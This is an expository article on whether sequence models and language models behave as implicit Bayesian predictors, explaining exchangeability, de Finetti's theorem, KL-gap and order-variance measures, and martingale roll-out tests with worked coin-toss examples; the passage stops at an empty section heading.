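# Are sequence models implicitly Bayesian? Definitions, tests and evidence

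## What does it mean for a predictor to be implicitly Bayesian?

A sequence model is a program that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Large language models, the best-known kind, predict the next word or fragment of a word in a text. Other sequence models predict temperatures, sensor readings or missing entries in a table. Many sequence models are transformers, neural networks that can use all the earlier items at once to make a prediction.

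To make predictions, a Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible explanations of the data, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each observation. A neural network usually has no explicit prior. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the data. The network is implicitly Bayesian if its predictions still match those of a Bayesian forecaster with some prior. When the order of the data carries no information, researchers can test for this using only the network's predictions.

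### Prediction rules and joint distributions

A predictor's context is the observations it has received so far. A prediction rule is a function that maps any context, including the empty one, to a probability distribution over the next observation. Mortimer, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes*, use this definition for neural networks, and Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, use essentially the same one for statistical models in general. The rule doesn't depend on how the output is computed, so a lookup table and a network with billions of weights implement the same prediction rule if they give the same forecast for every context.

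A rule forecasts one step at a time, but its forecasts also fix a probability for every whole sequence. By the chain rule of probability, one takes the rule's probability for the first observation, multiplies it by the probability for the second given the first, and carries on to the end:

q(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Multiplying a prediction rule's successive one-step forecasts gives its joint distribution. Every rule has exactly one, by the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. Dividing the joint probability of a context plus one more observation by the joint probability of the context recovers the one-step forecast. A claim about a rule's forecasts is therefore also a claim about the probabilities it assigns to whole datasets, and most tests for Bayesian behaviour depend on this.

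In regression problems, each observation pairs an input (say, a place and a date) with an output (the temperature there). The prediction rule predicts only the output, given the new input and the earlier pairs. The chain rule still applies, and any reordering of the data must keep each input with its output.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with a fixed but unknown probability θ. A Bayesian forecaster needs a prior for θ, and the simplest choice is the uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly between 0 and 1. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses for a given θ. After h heads and t tails, it is θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that it integrates to 1. The result is the posterior, the forecaster's distribution over θ given the data.

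To forecast the next toss, the forecaster averages θ over the posterior. Statisticians call a forecast of this kind the posterior predictive distribution, and for the uniform prior it comes out as a very short formula:

P(next toss is heads) = (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

Before any toss, the forecast probability of heads is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two. A forecaster who used the observed frequency instead would be certain of heads after a single head. Averaging over the posterior avoids this because it includes every value of θ, weighted by its probability given the data.

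Three tosses with two heads can come in three orders. The formula gives each of them the same probability:

| Sequence | First toss | Second toss | Third toss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 101 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 011 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

The individual forecasts differ from row to row, but their products are equal. This holds for any number of tosses. The denominators are 2, 3, 4 and so on, whatever the outcomes. The numerators are 1, 2, 3, … for successive heads, and the same for successive tails. A sequence of n tosses with h heads and t tails therefore has probability h! t! / (n + 1)!, which depends only on the counts.

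Now suppose a programmer who has never heard of Bayes' rule types the short formula into a program. The program contains no prior, posterior or integral, but it makes the same forecast as the Bayesian forecaster on every toss, so no experiment on its outputs could tell the two apart.

### Exchangeability and the prior nobody wrote down

A distribution over sequences is exchangeable if it gives a sequence the same probability in every order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution, called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), are exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. For example, tosses under the coin formula are exchangeable, but a first head raises the probability of a second from 1/2 to 2/3. Fortini and Petrone point out that a forecaster who treated the observations as independent would learn nothing, because the forecast would be the same whatever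 the data.

Exchangeability in this sense describes how a forecaster uses information, not the physical process behind the data. Fortini and Petrone give the example of drawing balls from an urn whose composition is fixed but unknown. A forecaster who judges the order of the draws uninformative will treat them as if someone had first picked the urn's composition at random from a prior and then drawn balls with replacement, even though nobody chose the composition that way.

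The "as if" in that example comes from a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the Italian probabilist who founded much of modern Bayesian thinking. De Finetti's theorem concerns infinite sequences: a distribution over them is exchangeable exactly when it is a mixture of i.i.d. models, that is, a weighted average of them. For a binary sequence with h ones and t zeros this means

q(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dπ(θ)

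where π is a probability distribution over θ. For other kinds of data, π is a distribution over all the possible distributions of a single observation. The weighting π is a prior in every respect. Dividing the joint probability of a context followed by a 1 by the joint probability of the context gives

q(1 | context) = ∫ θʰ⁺¹(1 − θ)ᵗ dπ(θ) / ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dπ(θ)

The denominator is the constant by which Bayes' rule rescales the posterior, so the right-hand side is the average of θ over the posterior. Any exchangeable rule therefore makes posterior predictive forecasts, whether or not its designer had a prior in mind. (The restriction to infinite sequences matters, since the theorem can fail for finite ones.)

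In the coin example, the forecasts determine the prior. The programmer's formula gives n heads in a row the probability 1/2 · 2/3 · … · n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). By the theorem, this must equal the average of θⁿ under the hidden prior, and the uniform distribution is the only distribution between 0 and 1 that has these averages for every n. Fortini and Petrone review a more general result by Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker. If the forecast for a binary sequence is a linear function of the observed share of ones at every length, the prior belongs to the Beta family, which includes the uniform distribution.

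De Finetti's theorem guarantees that an exchangeable prediction rule has exactly one prior, but it doesn't give a formula for that prior. For photographs, the prior would be a distribution over all possible distributions of photographs, and there is no reason to expect that it reduces to a few interpretable parameters. The theorem also doesn't help anyone choose a rule, because infinitely many distributions are exchangeable.

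An exchangeable rule can also have a poor prior. Take a rule that always forecasts heads with probability 1/2, whatever the earlier tosses were. Every sequence of n tosses has probability (1/2)ⁿ, so the rule is exchangeable, and its hidden prior puts all its weight on θ = 1/2. The rule is therefore Bayesian, but it cannot learn from the tosses. Fortini and Petrone recount a theorem that exchangeable forecasts converge to the observed frequencies with probability one, but that probability is measured under the rule's own joint distribution. The constant rule gives probability zero to the set of sequences in which the long-run frequency of heads is 80 per cent, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence for those sequences.

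### Defining the property by predictions

The phrase "implicitly Bayesian" comes from *Implicitly Bayesian Prediction Rules in Deep Learning* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2024), which applies it to algorithms that make the same predictions as some Bayesian model without an explicit prior or posterior. For data whose order carries no information, de Finetti's theorem reduces this to a checkable condition: the algorithm's joint distribution over the data must be exchangeable.

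Mlodozeniec and colleagues start from predictions because they object to how researchers usually make neural networks Bayesian. The usual method puts a prior on the weights, often an independent normal distribution for each, and then approximates the posterior. But a single weight in a large network has no meaning by itself, and hardly anyone holds beliefs about its value. People have beliefs about what the network should compute, for instance that similar inputs should get similar outputs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that a prior on weights reflects such beliefs only through the functions it makes likely. It then seems more direct to ask whether the predictions have the properties that Bayesian predictions must have.

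A network with no prior in its code may meet this definition, and a model with an explicit prior may fail to, because exact posteriors are usually too hard to compute and approximations can destroy exchangeability. Korshunova, Degrave and colleagues (2018) had already warned about such approximations in *BRUNO*. They also noted that in deep learning one may define the predictive distribution directly, and that this is consistent with Bayesian reasoning as long as the resulting process is exchangeable. Their own network was exchangeable by construction. It passed each observation through an invertible neural network, then modelled the transformed values with a statistical model known to be exchangeable. They did not see how to get the same guarantee for an ordinary recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time.

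Statisticians held this view long before neural networks worked well. De Finetti insisted that probability applies to observable events, and that parameters such as θ are only a device for predicting future observations from past ones. Fortini and Petrone work in this tradition. In what they call predictive modelling, or "Bayesian learning without the prior", the statistician specifies the forecasts and lets them determine the prior. Fortini adds in lecture slides that the method spares the statistician from assigning a prior to parameters that have no clear interpretation, although de Finetti's theorem implies that a prior still exists. However, forecasts specified directly don't always make the observations exchangeable. Pólya sequences, a family of rules that mix an initial guess with the observed frequencies, are exchangeable. The coin formula belongs to this family, with an initial guess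 of 1/2 that counts as much as two tosses. But Petrone (2025) notes in *Bayesian predictive-based uncertainty quantification* that smoothing the observed values a little, as one would naturally want to do with continuous data, generally destroys exchangeability.

Even a small, deliberate change to a classical formula can break exchangeability, so a neural network that has only learned to predict well is unlikely to satisfy it exactly. It is therefore more useful to measure how far a trained network's predictions depart from exchangeability.

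Petrone calls any prediction rule Bayesian, since it expresses learning through conditional probability, and treats exchangeability as a natural but not mandatory requirement for random samples. A narrower definition, which some rules fail, requires a rule to agree with some Bayesian model of exchangeable data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues measure this narrower kind of agreement. The narrower definition suits data such as survey responses or repeated coin tosses, but not ordinary prose, because a language model should give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" different probabilities.

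"Implicit Bayesian inference" is a different idea, despite the similar name. It is a hypothesis about where a model's behaviour comes from. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* describes it as a proposed explanation of why language models can pick up a task from a prompt. On this account, their training data resemble a mixture of many sources, so the best possible predictor learns to infer which source produced the data. A rule can be exchangeable for some reason other than inference of this kind, as the programmer's formula is.

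### Ignoring order, being exchangeable and having a good prior

A predictor's forecasts can ignore the order of the context without the predictor being implicitly Bayesian, as a rule for two binary symbols shows. The first symbol is 1 with probability 0.5. The second is 1 with probability 0.8 after a 1 and 0.4 after a 0.

A context of one symbol has no order, so the forecast that follows it cannot depend on order. Yet the rule gives different probabilities to the sequences 10 (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1) and 01 (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2).

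The sequence 00 has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and 11 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The sequences 10 and 01 contain the same symbols but have different probabilities, so the rule is not exchangeable, and no prior over coins can reproduce it.

The same fault appears in the probabilities the rule assigns before any data arrive. It makes the first symbol 1 with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, but an exchangeable distribution must give every position the same probability of a 1. Lowering the probability of a 1 after a 0 from 0.4 to 0.2 would fix both problems.

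Fortini and Petrone restate a theorem from 2000 that identifies what is missing. A rule for infinite sequences is exchangeable if and only if, for every context, the forecast ignores the order of the context and the next two observations have the same joint probability in either order. These conditions are sufficient because swapping two neighbouring observations changes neither the probability of the sequence through that pair, by the second condition, nor any later forecast, by the first. Any reordering is a series of such swaps, so it leaves the probability unchanged too. The two-symbol rule breaks the second condition at the first two observations.

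A predictor can ignore the order of its context at every length and still assign different probabilities to reorderings of the same sequence. Consider a rule that gives probability 0.9 to whichever symbol is more common in the context, and 0.5 to each when they are tied. The rule uses only the counts, so it ignores order. But it gives 110 the probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, and 101 the probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025. The converse does hold. If the joint distribution is exchangeable, the forecasts must ignore the order of the context, since they are ratios of joint probabilities that ignore it. Mortimer and colleagues draw this distinction for neural processes, networks that learn from many tasks to map a set of observed points to predictions at new inputs. The standard transformer version ignores the order of a fixed context by design, but this does not make its predictions consistent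 as the context grows.

Whether the prior is good is a separate question, and answering it requires a measure of predictive quality such as log loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Summed over a sequence, it equals minus the logarithm of the sequence's joint probability. Suppose that 100 tosses produce 80 heads. With natural logarithms, the uniform-prior formula has a total log loss of about 52.3, while the constant rule, which always forecasts 1/2, has 69.3, even though both are exactly exchangeable. With 50 heads, the uniform-prior formula does only slightly worse than the constant rule, with a loss of 71.4 against 69.3.

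The majority rule is not exchangeable, but it can still predict this coin far better than the constant rule does. If heads take the lead on the first toss and never lose it, the majority rule's log loss on the 80 heads and 20 tails is about 55.1. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy on such data would be right to prefer the majority rule.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from p. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. If p is the true source of the data, the divergence is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with q instead of p. Mortimer and colleagues report the KL gap, a divergence that measures how far a rule is from exchangeable. They also report log loss because, as they note, uninformative rules can be trivially implicitly Bayesian.

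## How does reordering the data measure the distance from Bayesian updating?

To measure how far a rule is from exchangeable, researchers shuffle a dataset, compute its joint probability again, and compare the results.

### The variance across orders

In 2024, Mlodozeniec and colleagues introduced a measure based on reordering the data. As Mortimer and colleagues describe it, one shuffles the data uniformly at random many times, computes the log of the joint probability the forecaster assigns to each ordering, and takes the variance of these values. The variance reflects how much the forecaster's total log loss on a dataset depends on the order of the observations, and it is zero for an exchangeable rule.

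The two-symbol rule discussed earlier assigns probability 0.1 to the sequence 10 and 0.2 to 01. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −2.303 and −1.609. Each lies 0.347 from their mean of −1.956, so the variance is 0.120. The datasets 11 and 00 have a variance of zero because swapping two equal symbols leaves the sequence unchanged. A variance of zero on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that a rule ignores order, and one has to average over many datasets.

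Mlodozeniec and colleagues used their measure to evaluate several prediction strategies. They also proved that an opponent can easily use bets to exploit an agent whose prediction rule is not implicitly Bayesian.

*Iterative Neural Autoregressive Distribution Estimator (NADE-k)* (2014) had earlier applied the same statistic to networks that can predict the variables of a single data point in any order. A joint distribution can be factorised in any order, so such a network should give a data point the same log probability whatever order it predicts the variables in. Over 128 random orders, the standard deviation was 3.5 nats (units of natural-log probability) for the least accurate network and 2.4 for the most accurate. The standard deviation across test points was about 23 nats. *Arbitrary Conditional Distributions with Energy* (2021) estimated the spread from 1,000 random orders and added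 a variance over 10 orders to the training loss. In both papers, each value stays labelled with its variable when the order changes, just as each output stays paired with its input in regression.

It is hard to tell from a variance of 0.120 how much harm the order dependence does. Mortimer and colleagues proposed an alternative that is easier to interpret.

### The symmetrised distribution and the KL gap

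Suppose that someone generates a sequence from a rule q and then shuffles it uniformly at random. The shuffled sequence follows the symmetrised distribution, which averages the rule's joint probability over all n! orderings π of the data:

q̂(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/n!) Σ_π q(x_π(1), …, x_π(n))

This distribution is exchangeable whatever q is. The KL gap is the KL divergence from q to q̂. For the two-symbol rule, symmetrising changes only the two mixed sequences. The last column of the table gives the probabilities under the uniform-prior coin formula, which will stand in for the true source of the data.

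| Sequence | Rule q | Symmetrised q̂ | Coin formula p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1/6 |
| 01 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1/6 |
| 00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1/3 |

The KL gap is 0.1 · log(0.1/0.15) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.15), or 0.017 nats. The sequences 11 and 00 contribute nothing.

Mortimer and colleagues prove that for any exchangeable true distribution p,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q̂ ‖ p) + KL(q ‖ q̂)

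In words, the rule's divergence from the truth is that of its symmetrised version plus the KL gap. (For the divergences to be finite, p must give positive probability to every sequence that q can produce.) The proof starts from the definition

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₓ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

where x runs over whole sequences. Multiplying and dividing by q̂(x) inside the logarithm splits the sum into two:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₓ q(x) log(q(x)/q̂(x)) + Σₓ q(x) log(q̂(x)/p(x))

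The first sum is the KL gap. For the second, we group the sequences that are reorderings of one another. Both q̂ and p are exchangeable, so log(q̂(x)/p(x)) is constant within each group, and a group's contribution to the sum depends only on its total probability under q. Symmetrising q spreads that probability evenly over the group without changing the total. We can therefore replace q(x) with q̂(x) in front of the logarithm, which turns the second sum into KL(q̂ ‖ p) and completes the proof. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums.

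In the two-symbol example, the rule's divergence from the coin formula is 0.0267 nats. The symmetrised version's divergence is 0.0097 nats, and the KL gap accounts for the other 0.0170 nats.

The KL gap doesn't depend on the true distribution p, so one can compute it without knowing where the data came from. The theorem also implies that KL(q ‖ p) is at least KL(q ‖ q̂) for every exchangeable p, so the KL gap is the distance from the rule q to the nearest exchangeable distribution, q̂.

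For sequences of fixed length, a rule's KL gap can be smaller than its distance from the nearest Bayesian model, but never larger. Suppose an urn holds one ball marked 1 and one marked 0, and someone draws both without replacement. The sequences 10 and 01 each have probability 1/2, so the KL gap is zero. But no prior over coins gives these probabilities, because a coin that can produce 10 can also produce 11.

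### Inputs and outputs

For regression, Mortimer and colleagues symmetrise the distribution of the outputs y given the inputs x, moving each input together with its output:

q̂(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/n!) Σ_π q(y_π(1), …, y_π(n) | x_π(1), …, x_π(n))

The KL gap is then the divergence from q to q̂ for given inputs, averaged over the true distribution of inputs. The same decomposition holds if the true distribution of outputs given inputs doesn't change when the pairs are reordered, and if the inputs are i.i.d. The proof uses only the exchangeability of the inputs, which is weaker than i.i.d. It needs exchangeability because a group now contains reorderings of the inputs too, and the argument fails if the inputs are more likely to arrive in some orders than in others.

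Mortimer and colleagues also give a version for inputs that are not i.i.d., which weights each ordering by how likely the inputs are to arrive in that order. This preserves the decomposition, but the measure can fail to detect order dependence. For example, if the inputs are distinct times that always arrive in chronological order, that ordering gets all the weight. The symmetrised distribution then equals the rule itself on every dataset that can occur, so the gap is zero however strongly the rule depends on order.

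### The model's own samples and real data

The KL gap averages over sequences drawn from the rule. Log loss, the usual measure of accuracy, averages over sequences drawn from the world, and the divergence that corresponds to it is KL(p ‖ q), with the arguments the other way round. A similar decomposition holds for it:

KL(p ‖ q) = KL(p ‖ q̂) + average over real datasets of G(x)

G(x) = log q̂(x) − average over π of log q(x_π(1), …, x_π(n))

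This follows because an exchangeable source is equally likely to produce every ordering of a dataset, so averaging the rule's log loss over orderings doesn't change its expected value. G(x) is the amount by which symmetrising reduces the log loss on the dataset x. It is never negative because, by Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

For a dataset with one 1 and one 0, the two-symbol rule has a G of log 0.15 + 1.956, or 0.059 nats. Such datasets occur a third of the time under the coin formula, so symmetrising would lower the log loss by 0.0196 nats on average. The KL gap is slightly smaller, at 0.0170 nats.

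G and the KL gap can also differ greatly. Suppose a rule gives a few orderings of a dataset almost no probability. Each one adds a very large loss to G, because the real data may well arrive in that order, but hardly affects the KL gap, because the rule almost never generates it.

Half the variance that Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed approximates G, the log loss saved. If the log probability of each ordering is the mean plus a deviation δ, then G is the logarithm of the average of exp(δ). For small deviations, exp(δ) is roughly 1 + δ + δ²/2, and since the deviations average to zero, G is roughly half the variance. In the two-symbol example, half the variance is 0.060 nats and the exact saving is 0.059. The approximation is poor for large spreads unless the log probabilities follow a normal distribution, in which case it is exact. For example, if a dataset has just two orderings and their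 log probabilities differ by 10 nats, half the variance is 12.5 but the saving is only 4.3.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) uses a one-step measure related to G. It averages a model's forecasts of the next observation over many orderings of the same context. It then computes how much lower the log loss of the averaged forecast would be than the average log loss of the individual forecasts, if the next observation followed a Bayesian reference forecast. Like G, this difference is never negative. It detects only dependence on the order of the context, so the majority rule discussed earlier would score zero even though it is not exchangeable.

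### Running the test

One can list all n! orderings of six observations (720) but not of forty, so in practice one samples orderings as follows.

1. Choose the number of observations n and a starting context, which stays fixed.
2. Obtain a sequence to score. For the KL gap, let the model generate it, adding each sampled observation to the context before the next prediction. For the log loss saved, take real observations.
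3. Draw K random orderings of the sequence.
4. In each ordering, add up the model's log probabilities for the successive observations. After every prediction, add the observation from the sequence to the context, whatever the model considered likely. This is called teacher forcing.
5. Average the K joint probabilities and take the logarithm. Compare it with the log probability in the original order for the KL gap, or with the mean of the K log probabilities for the log loss saved.
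6. Repeat for many sequences and average.

The probabilities in step 5 can be too small to average directly. For example, a particular sequence of 2,000 fair coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰², which standard floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. Working in log space avoids this by subtracting the largest log probability from all of them, exponentiating, averaging, taking the logarithm, and adding the largest value back. Averaging the log probabilities themselves doesn't work, because it gives the expected log loss of a single random order rather than the log loss of the symmetrised distribution.

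The total gap cannot shrink as n grows. Dropping the last observation from both q and q̂ cannot increase the divergence between them. The shortened q̂ is still exchangeable, so by the theorem it is no closer to the shortened q than the symmetrised version of the shortened q is. Results for different lengths are therefore hard to compare without the gap per observation, and even that figure can mislead. Mortimer and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the log-likelihood per data point, taken across orderings, fell as the set of points to predict grew. The total could still have grown, because the spread of a sum of many small independent effects grows more slowly than the number of points.

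The result also depends on the starting context, because the test covers only what happens after it. With ten heads already in its context, the majority rule forecasts heads with probability 0.9 for each of the next ten tosses, whatever they turn out to be. Its gap over those tosses is zero, so a researcher who started there would miss the fault. But developers don't usually train neural processes to predict from an empty context, so Mortimer and colleagues start from a few fixed data points.

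Finally, the shuffling must preserve the task. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* averages only over orderings that leave both the correct answer and the meaning of the question unchanged.

### A hybrid of the two versions

In their experiments, Mortimer and colleagues feed the real observations to the model one at a time for each ordering and record its forecast at each step, which is a normal distribution. They then draw samples from these forecasts and score them, but never add the samples to the context. To approximate the symmetrised distribution, they average over the forecasts from many orderings, which are also made with real data in the context. The resulting quantity is neither the KL gap nor the log loss saved. They interpret it as a measure of implicit Bayesianness when observations arrive one at a time.

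An exactly Bayesian forecaster scores above zero under this procedure. Suppose the coin formula predicts two tosses, A and B, which came up heads and tails respectively. If A comes first, the forecast probability of heads is 1/2 for A and then 2/3 for B. If B comes first, it is 1/2 for B and then 1/3 for A. Both sets of forecasts are correct Bayesian updates, but they differ as distributions over the pair. Their average divergence from their equal mixture is 0.028 nats, whereas the coin formula's KL gap is exactly zero.

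The difference arises because the samples never enter the context. As a result, the product of the forecasts is no longer the rule's joint distribution, and the score rises whenever a prediction depends on which points came before it, as it must for any model that learns. Mortimer and colleagues remark that exact inference in a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of unknown functions, has a KL gap of zero. This is true of the KL gap as defined, but generally not of the value computed this way. Two models with similar hybrid scores may only be learning from new points at a similar rate, so similar scores are weaker evidence about the models' consistency than equal KL gaps would be.

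In their main experiment, Mortimer and colleagues used 2,000 simulated datasets, each with 20 fixed starting points and 40 points to predict. They built the mixture from 256 orderings, averaged the divergence over 128 orderings, and drew 32 samples for each. A second experiment used 3 starting points and 100 points to predict. The results are relevant to whether neural processes update consistently, but the caution about the hybrid applies to them.

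### The effect of using few shuffles

Sampling K orderings introduces a bias whose direction depends on the version of the test. For real data, the mean of the K log probabilities is correct on average, but by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of the averaged probability is too low on average, and so is the estimated saving. With one ordering, the estimated saving is always zero. The variance estimate is unbiased for any K of at least two if it uses the usual divisor of K − 1.

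For sequences that the model generates, the estimate depends on whether the K orders include the original one. If they do, the average probability is at least 1/K times the probability in the original order, so the estimate cannot exceed log K, and it is too low on average. If all K orders are instead drawn at random, without including the original, the logarithm of the average probability is too low on average. The estimated gap is then too high on average and has no upper limit set by K.

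We can calculate the expected estimates exactly for the two-symbol rule. For the table, we assume that the orderings are drawn independently at random, except for the original order in estimates that include it. All values are in nats.

| Orderings K | KL gap, original order included | KL gap, original order left out | Log loss saved on one 1 and one 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0347 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0085 | 0.0258 | 0.0294 |
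| 10 | 0.0153 | 0.0187 | 0.0532 |
| Exact value | 0.0170 | 0.0170 | 0.0589 |

The two estimates of the KL gap err in opposite directions, so the true gap lies between their expected values and it makes sense to compute both. If the estimates are close together, K is probably large enough. Reporting only one would be misleading when they are far apart.

Ten orderings are nearly enough here because the probabilities differ only by a factor of two. Longer sequences can require many more. In the 2014 experiments, the standard deviation across orders reached 3.5 nats. If the log probabilities were normally distributed with that spread, half of the average probability would come from orderings at least 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. Only about one ordering in 4,300 is that probable, so a sample of 128 would usually contain none. If the normal assumption is reasonable, half the variance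 may then be a better estimate of the log loss saved than the direct calculation.

The ceiling of log K can be far below the largest possible gap, which is log n!. For 40 observations, log n! is about 110 nats, whereas log 256 is 5.5. Mortimer and colleagues don't say whether their 128 evaluation orderings were among the 256 in the mixture. The ceiling applies to their hybrid score for any evaluation orderings that were in the mixture, and the upward bias applies for the rest.

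### Why accuracy belongs beside the gap

The KL gap is only one of the decomposition's two terms. The other, KL(q̂ ‖ p), is the error that remains after symmetrising. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90 per cent or 10 per cent of the time, with equal chances, and someone tosses it three times. The majority rule has a KL gap of 0.008 nats and a total divergence from the truth of 0.025 nats. A rule that always forecasts 1/2 has no gap, but its divergence from the truth is 0.50 nats. Ranking the two rules by their gaps would therefore favour the one whose divergence from the truth is about twenty times larger.

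Mortimer and colleagues therefore plot each model's log loss against its gap, and add a second marker for the model's symmetrised version. The second marker helps separate error due to order dependence from error due to a poor implicit prior or too little learning.

Accuracy does, however, limit how far a rule can be from exchangeable. Both terms in each decomposition are non-negative, so symmetrising can reduce average log loss by at most KL(p ‖ q), the rule's excess log loss over the true distribution. Training on log loss reduces this excess. If the training data are exchangeable and the network comes within 0.01 nats of the best possible total loss on sequences of a given length, symmetrising can reduce its average loss on such sequences by at most 0.01 nats, even if nobody designed the network to ignore order. The bound holds only for data from the training distribution, and a network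 may be much further from exchangeable on other data.

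## How can a model's own simulated future be used as a test?

A researcher can also test a model using a roll-out, which is a continuation of the data that the model generates itself. The model samples from its forecast, adds the sample to the context, and repeats. These samples carry no new information about the world, so on average they should not change the model's forecast.

### The martingale property

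A prediction rule has the martingale property if, given any context, its forecast for the next observation equals its forecast for every later one. The forecast for two steps ahead is an average over the possible next observations y, weighted by the rule's own probabilities. The property therefore requires

Σ_y q(y | context) · q(a | context, y) = q(a | context)

for every context and every outcome a. Applying the equation repeatedly covers three or more steps. In general, a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is its current value, like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game. Here the quantity is the forecast probability of a.

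Every exchangeable rule has this property. The probability of the context, followed by a at the k-th later position, is a sum of joint probabilities, one for each way of filling the positions in between. Swapping the k-th later position with the next one leaves each joint probability unchanged, so the sum is also the probability of the context followed immediately by a. Dividing by the probability of the context shows that the forecasts for the two positions are equal.

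After one head, the uniform-prior coin formula forecasts heads with probability 2/3. A simulated toss comes up heads with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast to 3/4, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 1/2. The average forecast after the simulated toss is 2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before it. The majority rule fails this check because it forecasts heads with probability 0.9 after one head, but its average forecast after a simulated toss is lower. A simulated head leaves the forecast at 0.9 and a simulated tail produces a tie, which lowers it to 0.5, so the average is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.86.

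Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned the martingale property into a test for language models. In their example, a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. The company running the trial asks a language model to fill in the other 50 outcomes many times, and uses the completed trials to decide whether to continue. If the model lacks the martingale property, its average forecast for patient 51 can depend on whether it fills in that patient first or last, even though the trial's design rules out any effect of order. Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination", because the model changes its predictions by querying itself.

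### Drift, covariance and spread

Since nobody can check every context and every later observation, Falck and colleagues generate many roll-outs of m samples from a context of n observations and compute three statistics.

The drift statistic is the mean of the first half of each roll-out minus the mean of the second half, averaged over roll-outs. For binary data, the mean fully describes the forecast at each position. For continuous data, Falck and colleagues repeat the calculation with squared values.

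The covariance statistic averages (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) · zᵢ, where zᵢ is the i-th sample in a roll-out. Given everything up to zᵢ, the martingale property makes zᵢ₊₁ and zᵢ₊ₖ identically distributed, so the expected value is zero. This statistic can detect faults that leave the mean unchanged. For example, suppose a copying rule makes the first symbol 1 with probability 0.5 and then repeats the latest symbol with probability 0.8. Starting from an empty context, the probability of a 1 stays at 0.5 in every position. But the product of the first two symbols averages 0.40 and the product of the first and third averages 0.34, a difference of 0.06 instead of zero.

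The spread statistic measures the model's uncertainty about the parameter. Each roll-out gives one estimate of the parameter, computed from its m simulated samples alone (for a coin, the share of heads), and the statistic is the interquartile range of these estimates across roll-outs. If m grows in proportion to n, the spread under an ordinary Bayesian model shrinks like 1/√n. A slower decline suggests that the model learns inefficiently from its context or that its uncertainty is miscalibrated.

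However, a correct rate of decline is weak evidence of learning. When roll-outs are half as long as the context, about two thirds of the variance in the coin example is sampling noise, which shrinks at the same rate as the rest. The constant rule, which always forecasts 1/2, would therefore also show the correct rate, although it learns nothing. The two rules differ only in the size of the spread. After 25 heads in 50 tosses, the estimates from 25 simulated tosses have a standard deviation of 0.12 under the coin formula and 0.10 under the constant rule.

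### A Bayesian reference and short roll-outs

Even a perfectly Bayesian model won't score exactly zero for drift or covariance in a finite simulation. Falck and colleagues therefore generate roll-outs from a reference Bayesian model 300 times, compute the same statistics, and check whether the language model's values fall within the resulting range. For the coin and normal-distribution tests, they use 200 roll-outs per setting. With a nearly fair coin and roll-outs of 50 tosses, the drift statistic has a standard deviation of about 0.01 from chance alone, so the test cannot reliably detect a drift much smaller than 0.02.

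The reference model needs a prior, and the language model's implicit prior may differ from it. Falck and colleagues address this with the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which posteriors from all sufficiently regular priors approach the same normal distribution as data accumulate. In one of their settings, replacing the uniform prior with one that heavily favours tails moved the reference range by only about 0.0001. With enough data, a clear failure is therefore evidence against all regular priors, but it does not rule out an irregular one. The constant rule is exactly Bayesian, yet its spread could fall outside the range.

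Long roll-outs can fail the test simply because the language model switches from predicting coin tosses to doing something else. Falck and colleagues note that if this happens with probability p at each step, the probability of at least one departure in m steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If p is 1 per cent, this is 22 per cent for 25 steps and 87 per cent for 200. Such a failure reveals little about how the model learns from data, so they kept roll-outs to between half and twice the length of the context and discarded those with outlying averages. This made the test more lenient, but they still found violations in several language models.

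The model must also be unable to tell its own samples from the original data. Chat interfaces label the user's text and the model's text differently, so for GPT-4, Falck and colleagues requested one sample at a time and pasted it into the user's message before requesting the next.

### A martingale that depends on order

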